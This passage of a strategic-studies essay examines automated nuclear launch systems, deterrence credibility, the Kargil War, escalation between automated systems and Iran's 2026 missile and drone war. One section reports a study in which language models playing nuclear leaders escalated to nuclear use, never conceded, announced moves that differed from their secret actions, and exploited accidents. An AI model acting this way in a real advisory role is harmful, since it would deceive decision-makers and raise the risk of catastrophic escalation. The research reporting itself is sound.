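A real attacker would have to judge that evidence for itself. A secret system deters nobody, as the Soviet Union's silence about Perimeter showed. But anything a state reveals to prove that its system exists could also help an enemy attack it. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even an accurate copy of the code would not prove that the state had installed that program or switched it on.

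Announcing the conditions for launch can also help an attacker avoid meeting them. If an attacker knows that the system launches only after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership, it can attack with conventional weapons, leave a telephone line working or try to fake a reply from the leadership. Keeping the conditions vague makes them harder to evade, but it also leaves the attacker less sure which actions would trigger a launch. A state could reveal that the system responds to any large attack on its nuclear forces while keeping the sensors and thresholds secret.

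States also have a good reason to bluff. A false claim to have a dead hand is easy to make and cannot cause an accidental launch, so if such claims deter attacks, states without the machine will be tempted to make them. Suppose an attacker thinks that 20 per cent of states in this position would build one, and that all of those would announce it. If half of the others bluffed, only a third of the announcements would be true, and if all of them bluffed, the attacker would learn nothing from an announcement.

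The earlier example of a state with 50 warheads gives an idea of how convinced an attacker would have to be. That attacker held back only if the chance of retaliation was above 50 per cent, and a machine that never failed to recognise an attack raised it from about 26 to 61 per cent. Let m be the attacker's confidence that such a machine exists and is on. The attacker holds back if

0.87 × 0.7 × [m + (1 − m) × 0.42] > 0.5

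The chance that an order to fire reaches the launchers is 0.7, and if it does, the chance that at least one warhead arrives is 0.87. Without the machine, the chance that the leader survives and chooses to fire is 0.42. The attacker holds back if m, its confidence that the machine exists, is above about 0.69. If 20 per cent of states build the machine, the attacker's confidence would reach that level only if no more than about one in nine of the other states falsely claimed to have one.

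Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim can work even if the target isn't fully convinced, and that holds here too. The confidence needed depends on the stakes. If the attacker's gain were 40 per cent of its possible loss instead of half, m would need to be only about 0.41.

A state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, though a test shows only that the equipment can work. Its leader could also confirm the system privately to the rival government, or announce it publicly and so stake some reputation on it. Research suggests that staking reputation this way has some effect even in autocracies. A leader who is known to distrust the army, or who is losing a war, might be easier to believe because they have more reason to automate.

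A government's reputation is less useful for judging this threat than for judging ordinary ones. Rivals can see whether a government that threatens sanctions goes on to impose them. But a dead hand that deters attack never fires, so years of peace don't show whether it exists. A leak could expose a bluff and make later claims harder to believe, but an honest government has few comparable chances to be proved right.

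Attackers would probably trust their own spies more than anything the weaker state said. But a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, discussing how to check governments' promises, notes that militaries closely guard information about their use of AI. The weaker state might deliberately let some evidence leak, such as an order for sensors or a conversation between officers. An enemy with enough access to confirm that the system is real, though, may also be able to sabotage it.

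The hardware is the easiest part to show. A state could let satellites photograph its command bunkers under construction and announce test flights of its command rockets. This would prove that an order could get out after an attack. In the earlier example, removing doubt about that strengthened deterrence almost as much as removing doubt about the leader's will. The hardware would not prove that a machine gives the order, since the state would need the same equipment if officers gave it.

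### Automating the warning and leaving the decision to people

A state could also automate the signals it sends before a war and leave the decision to fight with its leaders. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea in a mathematical model that isn't specific to nuclear weapons. In the model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. The challenger doesn't know whether the defender is resolute and will fight if challenged, or irresolute and will give way. An irresolute defender has good reason to claim that it will fight.

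The defender has two standard ways to make the claim believable. It can "burn money", for example by mobilising troops, which costs the same whatever happens next. Or it can "burn bridges" by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. A dead hand is an extreme form of burning bridges because it is meant to make backing down impossible.

Burning money to show resolve is expensive because a resolute defender has to spend more than an irresolute one would be willing to match. In one numerical example, the contested prize is worth 0.8 to an irresolute defender, and 40 per cent of challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. Being thought resolute is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to an irresolute defender, so a resolute one has to spend at least that much to prove that it isn't bluffing.

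Sawada and colleagues suppose instead that the defender adopts a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule sets which costly action the state will take if it turns out to be resolute and which if it doesn't, and a law or an algorithm carries it out. An irresolute government can't then choose to imitate a resolute one, so the two signals only have to differ. The least costly signal available is enough, and in the example it costs 0.1 instead of 0.32.

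The best rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal, so that doing nothing shows the defender is resolute. If the defender will probably be resolute, it saves money by taking the costly action only when it is not. With an 80 per cent chance of being resolute, this cuts the average cost of signalling from 0.08 to 0.02.

In the model, committing to a rule reduces the burden of signaling without making war more likely. Burning bridges can still serve the defender better if the penalty for backing down is high enough, but it can lead to more wars. A very high penalty can force an irresolute defender to fight challengers that nothing would have deterred. A low penalty encourages bluffing, so challengers test defenders more often and sometimes face one that is willing to fight.

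Sawada and colleagues see the beginnings of such rules in existing alert systems, which link levels of threat to planned actions. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Russians would know immediately if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. A weaker nuclear state might similarly program its forces to send out submarines or disperse launchers as a crisis worsened, which would also help those forces survive. Its leaders would still decide whether to fire.

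An automated signal is easier to observe than a dead hand, because rivals could watch it work in repeated crises. But the model assumes that the challenger can see the rule and that the defender can't change it later. Sawada and colleagues leave open what happens if leaders can interfere with the algorithm. Leaders could also feed it false information about their own resolve, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

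The signals would not solve the problem of decapitation either. They help a challenger judge whether the leaders are willing to fight, but a state whose leaders expect to die in the first minutes of an attack would still need officers or a machine to give the order to retaliate.

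## What a protected state and its rivals would do next

Suppose the weaker state's enemies believe, correctly, that enough of its weapons would survive an attack and that the order to fire would reach them. A rational enemy would no longer try to disarm it. Peace doesn't necessarily follow, because the protected state may take risks it used to avoid, and its rivals will look for ways around the protection.

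### The stability-instability paradox

In 1954 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb, by making total war less likely, made limited war more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea, now called the stability-instability paradox. Snyder's much-cited 1965 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), reported a common view that a more stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts more likely, but added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

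If two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, a nuclear war would destroy both. Neither would start one over a border province, and both know it. The threat of nuclear war therefore doesn't protect the province, and the state with the stronger army can take it.

During the Cold War, NATO feared that the Soviet Union would reason this way about western Europe. According to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005), the United States responded by deliberately making nuclear escalation more likely. It stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons in the path of a Soviet invasion.

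On this logic, a stable nuclear balance favours the side with better conventional forces, usually the stronger state. A dead hand that fires only after nuclear explosions could protect a small country from a nuclear first strike but still leave it open to invasion. The Friday Times' *Strategic Stability and Deterrence in South Asia* likewise argues that assured retaliation in general often fails to deter conventional attacks.

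### The Kargil War

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Many officials in India's defence ministry and intelligence agencies then assumed that these weapons, together with India's stronger army, would discourage a Pakistani incursion, according to Outlook India's *Beyond a Smoking Barrel*. Early in 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, near Kargil. They took a strip of mountains 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. Pakistan claimed the soldiers were local insurgents.

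India increased its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July, but ruled out a full-scale war. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting. Pakistan withdrew in July under an arrangement brokered by the United States.

Kapur thinks Pakistan dared to attack at Kargil because a larger war might have turned nuclear. That risk held India back and was likely to bring in foreign mediators. Most scholars see the mechanism the other way around and treat Kargil as a textbook case of the paradox, in which nuclear weapons made a small war seem safe. But if nuclear escalation had really been unlikely, Kapur argues, India could have answered with an invasion and won, since it had nearly 1.2 million soldiers on active duty and Pakistan had about 550,000.

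Kapur's best evidence comes from interviews. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, told him that senior Pakistani officers had felt free to back insurgents in Kashmir because India "could not resort to conventional war" against a nuclear power. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said India was deterred because a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand". Both recollections come from the Pakistani side, and Jilani had an obvious interest in presenting Pakistan's weapons as effective. But they match both countries' behavior better than the standard account does.

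Optimists such as Kenneth Waltz emphasise that Kargil and later crises stayed below full-scale war. This fits Kapur's account, because the same fear of nuclear escalation could have encouraged Pakistan to start the fighting and India to limit it. Pakistan's gamble still failed, as it lost hundreds of soldiers and the territory it had seized, was diplomatically isolated, and had a military coup that October.

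If Kapur is right, India held back because it feared that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons first if it were losing. How much an automated system would add to that fear depends heavily on its trigger. A machine that fires only after nuclear explosions would add little, because India could defeat Pakistan's army without setting it off. A machine that fires when enemy tanks cross a line would add much more.

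After Kargil, many Indian leaders decided that Pakistan had been bluffing. George Fernandes, a former defence minister, said India might lose part of its population in a nuclear exchange, while Pakistan "may have been completely wiped out". A weaker state has a strong motive to choose the more dangerous trigger once its enemy begins to talk like this.

### Defending a homeland and shielding a conquest

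A state's threat to avenge the destruction of its own capital is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war over another state's province. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which uses threats to prevent a change, from compellence, which uses them to force one, such as the handover of territory. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 30 per cent for threats by other states.

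Sechser and Fuhrmann illustrate this with Kashmir. Pakistan could hardly take the region with nuclear weapons, which would kill the people it wants to rule and might leave parts of the land uninhabitable. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but carrying out that threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps foreign intervention. Pakistan has lived without Indian-held Kashmir for decades, so its survival doesn't depend on getting it.

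Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis, even if both sides could retaliate after a first strike. The larger arsenal reduces what its owner expects to lose in a nuclear war, so the owner can run a higher risk of one.

Some invented figures show how this works. A state will accept a risk of nuclear war up to roughly

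value of what is at stake ÷ loss in a nuclear war

Suppose two states both value an island at 20, and in a nuclear war the stronger one would lose 100 and the weaker one 200. The stronger state will accept a risk of war of up to 20 per cent and the weaker one only 10 per cent, so the weaker state gives way first. If a dead hand raises the stronger state's expected loss to 150, its limit falls to 13 per cent, but the weaker state still gives way first. Now suppose the dispute is over the weaker state's own territory, which it values at 40 and the stronger state values at 20. The weaker state's limit rises to 20 per cent, above the stronger state's 13, so the stronger state gives way first. This result is consistent with de Gaulle's rule that deterrence is proportional to the stake.

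The evidence for Kroenig's theory is disputed. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted 20 crises in his study and found that the side with more weapons had won only 10. They also argued that some of those wins were successes for deterrence, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China didn't attack. Kroenig distrusted the data behind their study because some of the results suggested that weak states were better at coercion than strong ones.

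Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data. After they corrected an error and adjusted for the small number of cases, the probability of seeing a pattern that strong by chance rose from 0.3 per cent to about 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit. Winning was more consistently associated with having an assured second-strike capability, which an automated system is supposed to provide. They warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises.

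Any such count may also mislead because states choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, point out that a state expecting to lose will usually stay out. The states that do enter are fairly evenly matched, so the winner is hard to predict. The size of the arsenals should matter more when a threat takes its target by surprise. An earlier draft of the paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

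A state can also get around the weakness of compellence by seizing territory first and then threatening anyone who tries to take it back. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* describes how a state could do this, as Russia did in Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz tested an automated threat of this kind in their Estonia experiments, in which some British politicians became more willing to give way. The technology isn't limited to self-defence, because the government that owns the machine decides which borders it guards.

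### The stronger state's options

The stronger state can accept that it is vulnerable and act with restraint. This response takes the least effort, and it is the safest if the weaker state wants only to survive. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest discouraging other states from automating by announcing in advance that any state caught building an automated launch system will face economic sanctions. The threat would do little to deter a country like North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions.

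#### Attacking before the system is ready

A government that expects a protected rival to become aggressive may prefer to attack first. In the earlier example of a state with 50 warheads, the chance of retaliation was about 26 per cent without a machine and 61 per cent with one. Suppose the stronger state rates the harm from retaliation at 100 and the expected harm from living with a protected rival at F. A preventive attack looks worthwhile if F is above 26 while the machine is being built, but only if F is above 61 once it is finished. A government that puts F at 40 would attack during construction but not afterwards.

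The weaker state therefore has a reason to keep the machine secret until it works and then announce it at once. But if the secret leaks, the enemy learns that the machine is being built but doesn't work yet.

The estimate of F depends partly on how useful nuclear weapons are for coercion. Some Israelis and Americans called for war to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in 2013 that fears of Iranian nuclear blackmail were at least somewhat overblown. A government that shares their view has less reason to attack any state that is about to become secure.

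The danger may continue after the system is finished. Arms Control Wonk notes that the worst crises between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly came in the first fifteen years of their nuclear rivalry, before the two sides had learned each other's limits. A new automated system could bring back some of that uncertainty.

#### Better defences and more weapons

The stronger state could instead build better missile defences, and the weaker one would then look for a way past them, as Russia has with its Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would take more than a day and a half to reach New York. It also couldn't hit inland command centres or missile silos, so they think it improves Russia's deterrent only slightly. It might do more for a state whose enemy's important targets are mostly on the coast. Horowitz and colleagues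 add, citing Snyder's paradox, that a more confident Kremlin might take more risks.

If Kroenig is right that a larger arsenal lets a state run more risk, more warheads would help the stronger state, and the weaker state would have the same reason to catch up. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to have around 1,500 warheads by 2035. Extra American warheads would limit the damage from Chinese retaliation only if the United States could find the Chinese weapons and hit them in time.

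The weaker state's threats could also speed up the arms race. In the British surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz found that an automated nuclear threat made the public more willing to spend on the military and less willing to disarm than a vague warning did. A state that publicizes its dead hand may therefore face a better-armed enemy a few years later.

#### Automating in turn

The stronger state has little need to copy the machine, and Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries to strengthen their own second-strike forces instead. But a government that fears being slower than its rivals might automate its warning systems, alert levels or conventional forces, and these automated systems could react to the weaker state's machine.

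### When two automated systems react to each other

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American shares within minutes, before the market recovered. Military systems that react to each other could also move too fast for people to intervene, and a missile strike can't be reversed the way those losses were.

Suppose two states let software set the alert level of their forces. State A's system goes to 1.5 times the level it observes in B, and B's goes to only 0.8 times the level it observes in A. B's engineers might think their system calms things down. But each full round multiplies the alert level by

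1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

After ten rounds, a small false reading has grown to about six times its original size. If A's factor were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the product would be 0.96 and the alarm would slowly fade. Each state can test its own software, but not how the two systems behave together, because the other state keeps its rules secret.

The speed of the spiral determines whether anyone can stop it. If each of the ten rounds takes a day, the two governments have ten days to notice and telephone each other. At a minute per round they have only ten minutes, which is less than the 33 minutes that the false alarm in the American warning system lasted in June 1980.

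Secret rules can also cause what Horowitz and colleagues call inadvertent escalation, in which a state does something on purpose without knowing that it crosses the other side's red line. A state might consider jamming a radar a modest step, while the other side's software classifies it as the start of an attack.

Two systems that fire only after nuclear explosions are much safer, because rising alert levels can't set them off. But if leaders on both sides have switched their systems on and then lost contact with them, one accidental launch could start a full exchange, because explosions from the first system's missiles would trigger the second. The systems would keep firing even where people might have stopped after one or two explosions.

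The counter-argument is that everyone can see this danger and will take care to avoid it. Albert Wohlstetter, usually a pessimist about deterrence, wrote that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers "every inducement" to reduce the risk of accidental war. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and nuclear states have spent heavily to prevent one. Two governments with dead hands might agree on hotlines, keep their forces apart and avoid anything that could look like an attack.

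This is a good reason to expect careful design in peacetime, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, because each side may try to exploit the other's caution. Pakistan's leaders expected India to be careful, which encouraged them to attack. Fear also restrained the superpowers because the people in charge could hesitate at the last moment, whereas an automated system has only the caution its designers built into it.

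### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. This is the King's College London study with the 95 per cent rate of nuclear use, which Singer thought was weak evidence about real wars. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is still among the most capable. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

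The two fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and better technology, while the other had 347 warheads, a larger army and a more vulnerable command system. In each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

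Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Some models then tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that they would now look reckless to the opponent.

In the simulations, nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and warnings as well as strikes. They did so after 18 per cent of actions at or above the level of battlefield nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2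 into all-out war.

Deadlines changed how the models behaved. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75 per cent. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models also argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, which is the reasoning behind a preventive attack.

Payne concludes that a crisis can escalate faster when both sides believe each other's threats. That would weaken the case for using more believable threats to keep the peace, but the evidence comes from only three games in which a model played itself.

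| Model playing itself | How credible the two sides were | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two high-credibility games went in opposite directions, and in the 40-turn game neither side escalated beyond nuclear signalling. The least credible pair reached the nuclear level first. These results suggest that the model's character mattered more than whether the threats were believable.

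The scoring also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that backed down usually lost territory. The models also had no citizens to lose in a nuclear war, whereas real leaders do and so have much stronger reasons to stop.

We therefore can't use the 25 per cent figure to estimate how often governments would give way to a nuclear threat. The games also don't measure how many attacks deterrence prevents, because every game began with a crisis already under way. Payne didn't test a dead hand either, since each model could make a new choice every turn. The games are better evidence about the models themselves. If a government let such models advise it or set its alert levels, a model that looked cautious in testing might become aggressive as a deadline approached.

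## Whether drones and missiles could protect a state without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. A weaker state without them might still threaten a lesser but still assured retaliation by keeping so many cheap missiles and drones that no first strike could destroy them all. Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, use the term "precise mass" for large numbers of low-cost, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. Iran had built its defence around missiles and drones, so the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 is the best test so far of whether such weapons can deter a much stronger enemy.

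### Punishing an attacker or stopping it

Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that the harm it suffers in return will outweigh the gains even if it succeeds. Asadian explains in *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* that Iran relied on punishment because it could not stop American or Israeli strikes. A dead hand also relies purely on punishment, since it acts only after the attack. Drones can be used for denial, by sinking landing ships or destroying tanks at the border, or for punishment, by burning a refinery far from the fighting.

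Nuclear damage is so great that even a small chance of it may deter an attacker. Drones are almost certain to hit something, but the attacker may be able to bear the damage. If the attacker expects to gain 50 from the war and lose 40 to drones, it will attack even when it is sure of retaliation. Automating the launch would not deter it, so AI would have to increase the damage to help a state without nuclear weapons.

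### What AI adds

A basic attack drone flies to coordinates its crew entered before launch, usually using satellite navigation. The enemy can jam or fake the satellite signal, and can also jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone. Onboard software can get around both problems by comparing the ground below with stored images and recognising the target at the end of the flight. Schwartz and Horowitz note that more autonomy makes drones less vulnerable to electronic warfare.

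This matters most against moving targets. To hit a fixed target such as a refinery, a drone may need only coordinates and a jam-resistant receiver. Debris found in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) suggests that Iran fired at least one Russian-made drone with such a receiver, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Singer reports that Iran used AI to help track and target moving objects, from tankers to American helicopters.

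AI could also coordinate large attacks so that many weapons arrive at once. Suppose a defence can engage 50 incoming weapons at a time and stops 90 per cent of those it engages. If 300 weapons arrive in six separate waves of 50, 30 get through, but if they all arrive together, 255 get through. Drones could also share what they see and divide the targets among themselves, but they would have to communicate, and the enemy could try to jam their signals.

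Scattered units need little AI to launch after headquarters is lost, because an officer with a list of targets and a clock can do it. Software could help an isolated crew find new targets or choose when to leave cover. Singer describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles before the American drones circling overhead found them.

Defenders can use cheap drones too. CSIS estimates that a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as an Iranian Shahed attack drone, which costs roughly $35,000. But Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials say these drones succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. At a 60 per cent success rate, three of them would stop a Shahed about 94 per cent of the time for at most $12,000, if their failures are independent. Cheap attack drones could therefore lose their cost advantage, although defenders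 would still need expensive interceptors against ballistic missiles.

### Iran's threat and the officers who carried it out

On 1 February 2026 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, warned that an American attack would start a "regional war" (OPB, *Iran’s supreme leader warns any US attack would spark ‘regional war’*, 2026). On 19 February Iran told the UN secretary-general that it would treat the bases and other assets of the "hostile force" in the region as legitimate targets (Ward and Singh, *Iran tells UN chief it will respond decisively*, 2026). Iran also warned of "unpredictable and uncontrolled consequences", according to the text published by Eghtesad Online (2026).

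The United States expected Iran to attack its Gulf bases with missiles and moved troops and equipment out beforehand, according to Foreign Affairs. Iran's threat therefore failed to prevent the war even though the United States expected Iran to carry it out.

Iran's earlier rounds of retaliation had made its punishment look bearable. Asadian writes that advance warning helped prevent American deaths when Iran fired at American bases in Iraq in 2020. In April 2024 Israel and its allies intercepted most of the more than 200 drones and missiles that Iran launched. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 500 missiles at Israel, and Israeli forces reported that only 31 struck populated areas. According to Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran’s missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*, the analysts Grajewski and Panda compare such launches to "live-fire training exercises" for Iran's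 enemies. In July 2025 Hors d’Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War Part II* predicted that Iran's remaining ability to punish Israel would probably not deter another war. A nuclear threat is less exposed to this problem, because a state can deter for decades without firing a warhead.

Iran had given lower-level commanders authority in advance, a practice called pre-delegation. RFE/RL reports that the Revolutionary Guards reorganised around 2009 into 31 provincial commands, whose commanders can make decisions if they lose contact with Tehran. L'Orient Today's *Revolutionary Guard in command during war adopts a stricter stance* reported that mid-level officers had authority to strike neighbouring states. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were acting on general instructions "given to them in advance". There is no public evidence that a machine ordered any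 of the launches.

The arrangement let Iran retaliate even after its leader was killed. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles fired at the Gulf states on 1 March, the day after Khamenei's death. But according to The Soufan Center (2026), Araghchi blamed strikes on Oman on units that the government could not reach directly. This may have been an excuse to disown an attack on a neighbour. If it was true, it shows the danger that Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) describes, of a military acting on delegated authority "with no one capable of recalling it". The danger would be greater with nuclear weapons, because a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war and could not be settled with an apology, as a mistaken drone strike on a port can be.

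### What the weapons did

In the 39 days before the ceasefire of 8 April, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). They destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and seven American service members died. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes in the same period.

Defences stopped most of Iran's weapons. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) reports that Israel intercepted almost 90 per cent of the 650 medium-range missiles fired at it, and that the attacks killed 24 civilians. Iran also damaged at least eleven American bases and hit several radars that guide missile defences. Some Gulf states reported interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, but the weapons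 that got through kept damaging energy facilities.

The retaliation weakened quickly. After the 1,206 launches of 1 March, Iran fired between 190 and 392 weapons a day at the Gulf states for the next week. The Soufan Center reported that by early April a Western official thought Iran could still fire 15 to 30 ballistic missiles and 50 to 100 drones a day at all its targets. CSIS lists several possible reasons for the decline, including the destruction of launchers, a decision to save missiles and a breakdown of command. If command broke down, isolated officers could keep firing but could not organise the massed attacks that overwhelm defences.

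Iran did more economic harm by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 23.2 million barrels of oil and refined products a day in early 2025. Asadian notes that Iran doesn't have to close the strait completely, because the threat of mines, missiles and drones raises insurance costs and keeps ships away. In March the United States told the Security Council that it was fighting partly to ensure "the free flow of maritime commerce" there (United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026)), but Iran kept it from achieving that aim for months. However, Iran's own exports use the same strait, and its neighbours now have a stronger reason to build pipelines that avoid it.

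Predictions that Iran would soon run out of weapons proved wrong. During the fighting, JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* suggested that Iran might lose the ability to fire medium-range missiles at Israel within a week. US Central Command later said it had destroyed more than 85 per cent of Iran's missile and drone production sites (Stroul, *The Middle East Power Paradox*, 2026). Yet American intelligence estimated in November that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles*, 2026), about half its pre-war arsenal (i24NEWS, *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal*, 2026). American officials had low confidence in the estimate because the missiles are hard to track.

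### How the damage compares with a nuclear strike

A nuclear state would be very secure if half its weapons survived nine months of war. In the earlier example of a state with 50 warheads and a reliable launch order, it was enough for one in twenty to survive. Iran needed a far larger share of its weapons to survive because each one does so little damage.

Suppose, generously, that each of the 2,200 missiles carried a tonne of explosive and each of the 4,400 drones carried 150 kilograms. The total would be just under 2,900 tonnes, about a twentieth of the yield of one early French atomic bomb. This overstates the difference, because many small explosions destroy a larger area than one big explosion of the same total power. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with

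yield^(2/3)

By this measure, a nuclear bomb with a yield of 60,000 tonnes equals about 1,500 one-tonne warheads. Iran's whole campaign would have matched about two such bombs if every weapon had got through. Defences stopped 80 to 90 per cent of them, so the campaign matched between a fifth and a half of one bomb, spread over several countries and 39 days. A nuclear bomb would also cause fires and radiation.

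The speed of the destruction matters as much as the total amount. Nuclear missiles could destroy several of the attacker's cities within an hour, before it could react. During Iran's attacks, people had time to reach shelters, and the United States and Israel had time to destroy launchers and decide whether to go on. One advantage of slow punishment is that the weaker state can offer to stop, which gives the attacker a reason to negotiate that it would not have if its cities were already destroyed.

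### Whether retaliation limited the war

American aims did narrow, from goals that included regime change to a focus on nuclear negotiations and reopening the strait. Iran's retaliation probably contributed, but so did the Iranian government's survival, and the strait needed reopening only because of the war. Retaliation also did not make the war short. A deal signed in June collapsed in July, and hostilities continued into the autumn. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran was aiming for attrition, gradually increasing its enemies' losses over a long confrontation.

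The evidence is better that the retaliation discouraged later escalation. ABC News' *Why Trump held off on latest Iran escalation threat* (2026) reports that President Trump put off a major escalation in July after General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that it would further deplete American munitions. Iran had caused part of that depletion. Breaking Defense cites estimates that the United States had used more than half of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. Trump denied that munitions were short, and ABC's sources called the munitions supply one factor among many.

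In November Trump told advisers that he might hold off on new strikes if Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen avoided further provocations (Banco, Pamuk and colleagues, 2026, *Trump tells advisers he may hold off on Iran attacks*). He said publicly that he was acting "at the request of the nations that I am looking to protect", which are within range of Iran's missiles. The war had also raised fuel prices, and Vice President JD Vance cited it as the reason Republicans had lost Congress that month.

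Trump had other reasons to hold back. American intelligence analysts had concluded in July that strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The expected gain from more bombing had therefore fallen while the expected loss had risen. The same arsenal did not persuade everyone. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was reportedly still pressing for another offensive in November, even though his own military intelligence warned that it could set off a war on several fronts, according to Stephen N R (2026), in *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*

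### What other weak states could learn from Iran

In *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, Armstrong (2026) argues that Iran's missiles and drones succeeded strategically despite its heavy tactical losses, because Iran kept damaging refineries and blocking tankers. An essay from the Hoover Institution likewise stresses that large numbers of cheap weapons can impose disproportionate costs on the United States and its allies. On this view, the next government that considers attacking a state like Iran will expect to suffer much more harm, which could make such forces a better deterrent after the war than before it.

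Hatzidiakos, in *The strategy Iran built for forty years*, puts more weight on the failure to prevent the war. Iran had spent decades trying to make an attack intolerable, and its enemies attacked anyway. That failure matters more to a government that wants to survive, since Khamenei did not benefit from anything Iran's missiles achieved after his death. Drones and missiles can hurt a stronger state in a war and make it more cautious about starting another, but they can't threaten its existence, so they are a weaker kind of deterrent than mutually assured destruction. They can still deter an attacker that expects to gain little.

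One war can't show how often drones and missiles protect a state without nuclear weapons. Iran's arsenal may have prevented attacks in earlier years, and nobody can count those. Iran also had an advantage in the Strait of Hormuz that few other weak states could copy. But it faced the strongest air force in the world, so the same weapons might do better against a regional rival.

Iran's missiles could not reach the American mainland, so Iran punished the countries that hosted American forces. The attacks gave those countries a reason to ask Washington for restraint, but they also made Iran new enemies. The Security Council condemned Iran's "egregious" attacks on the Gulf states, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*. Several of those states also struck Iran.

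Being close to having a nuclear weapon didn't protect Iran either. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. Hatzidiakos fears that the failure of Iran's strategy will nevertheless speed up the spread of nuclear weapons in the region. A government that wants its own bomb for protection would first have to get through the years before the bomb is ready, which is when Iran's enemies attacked.
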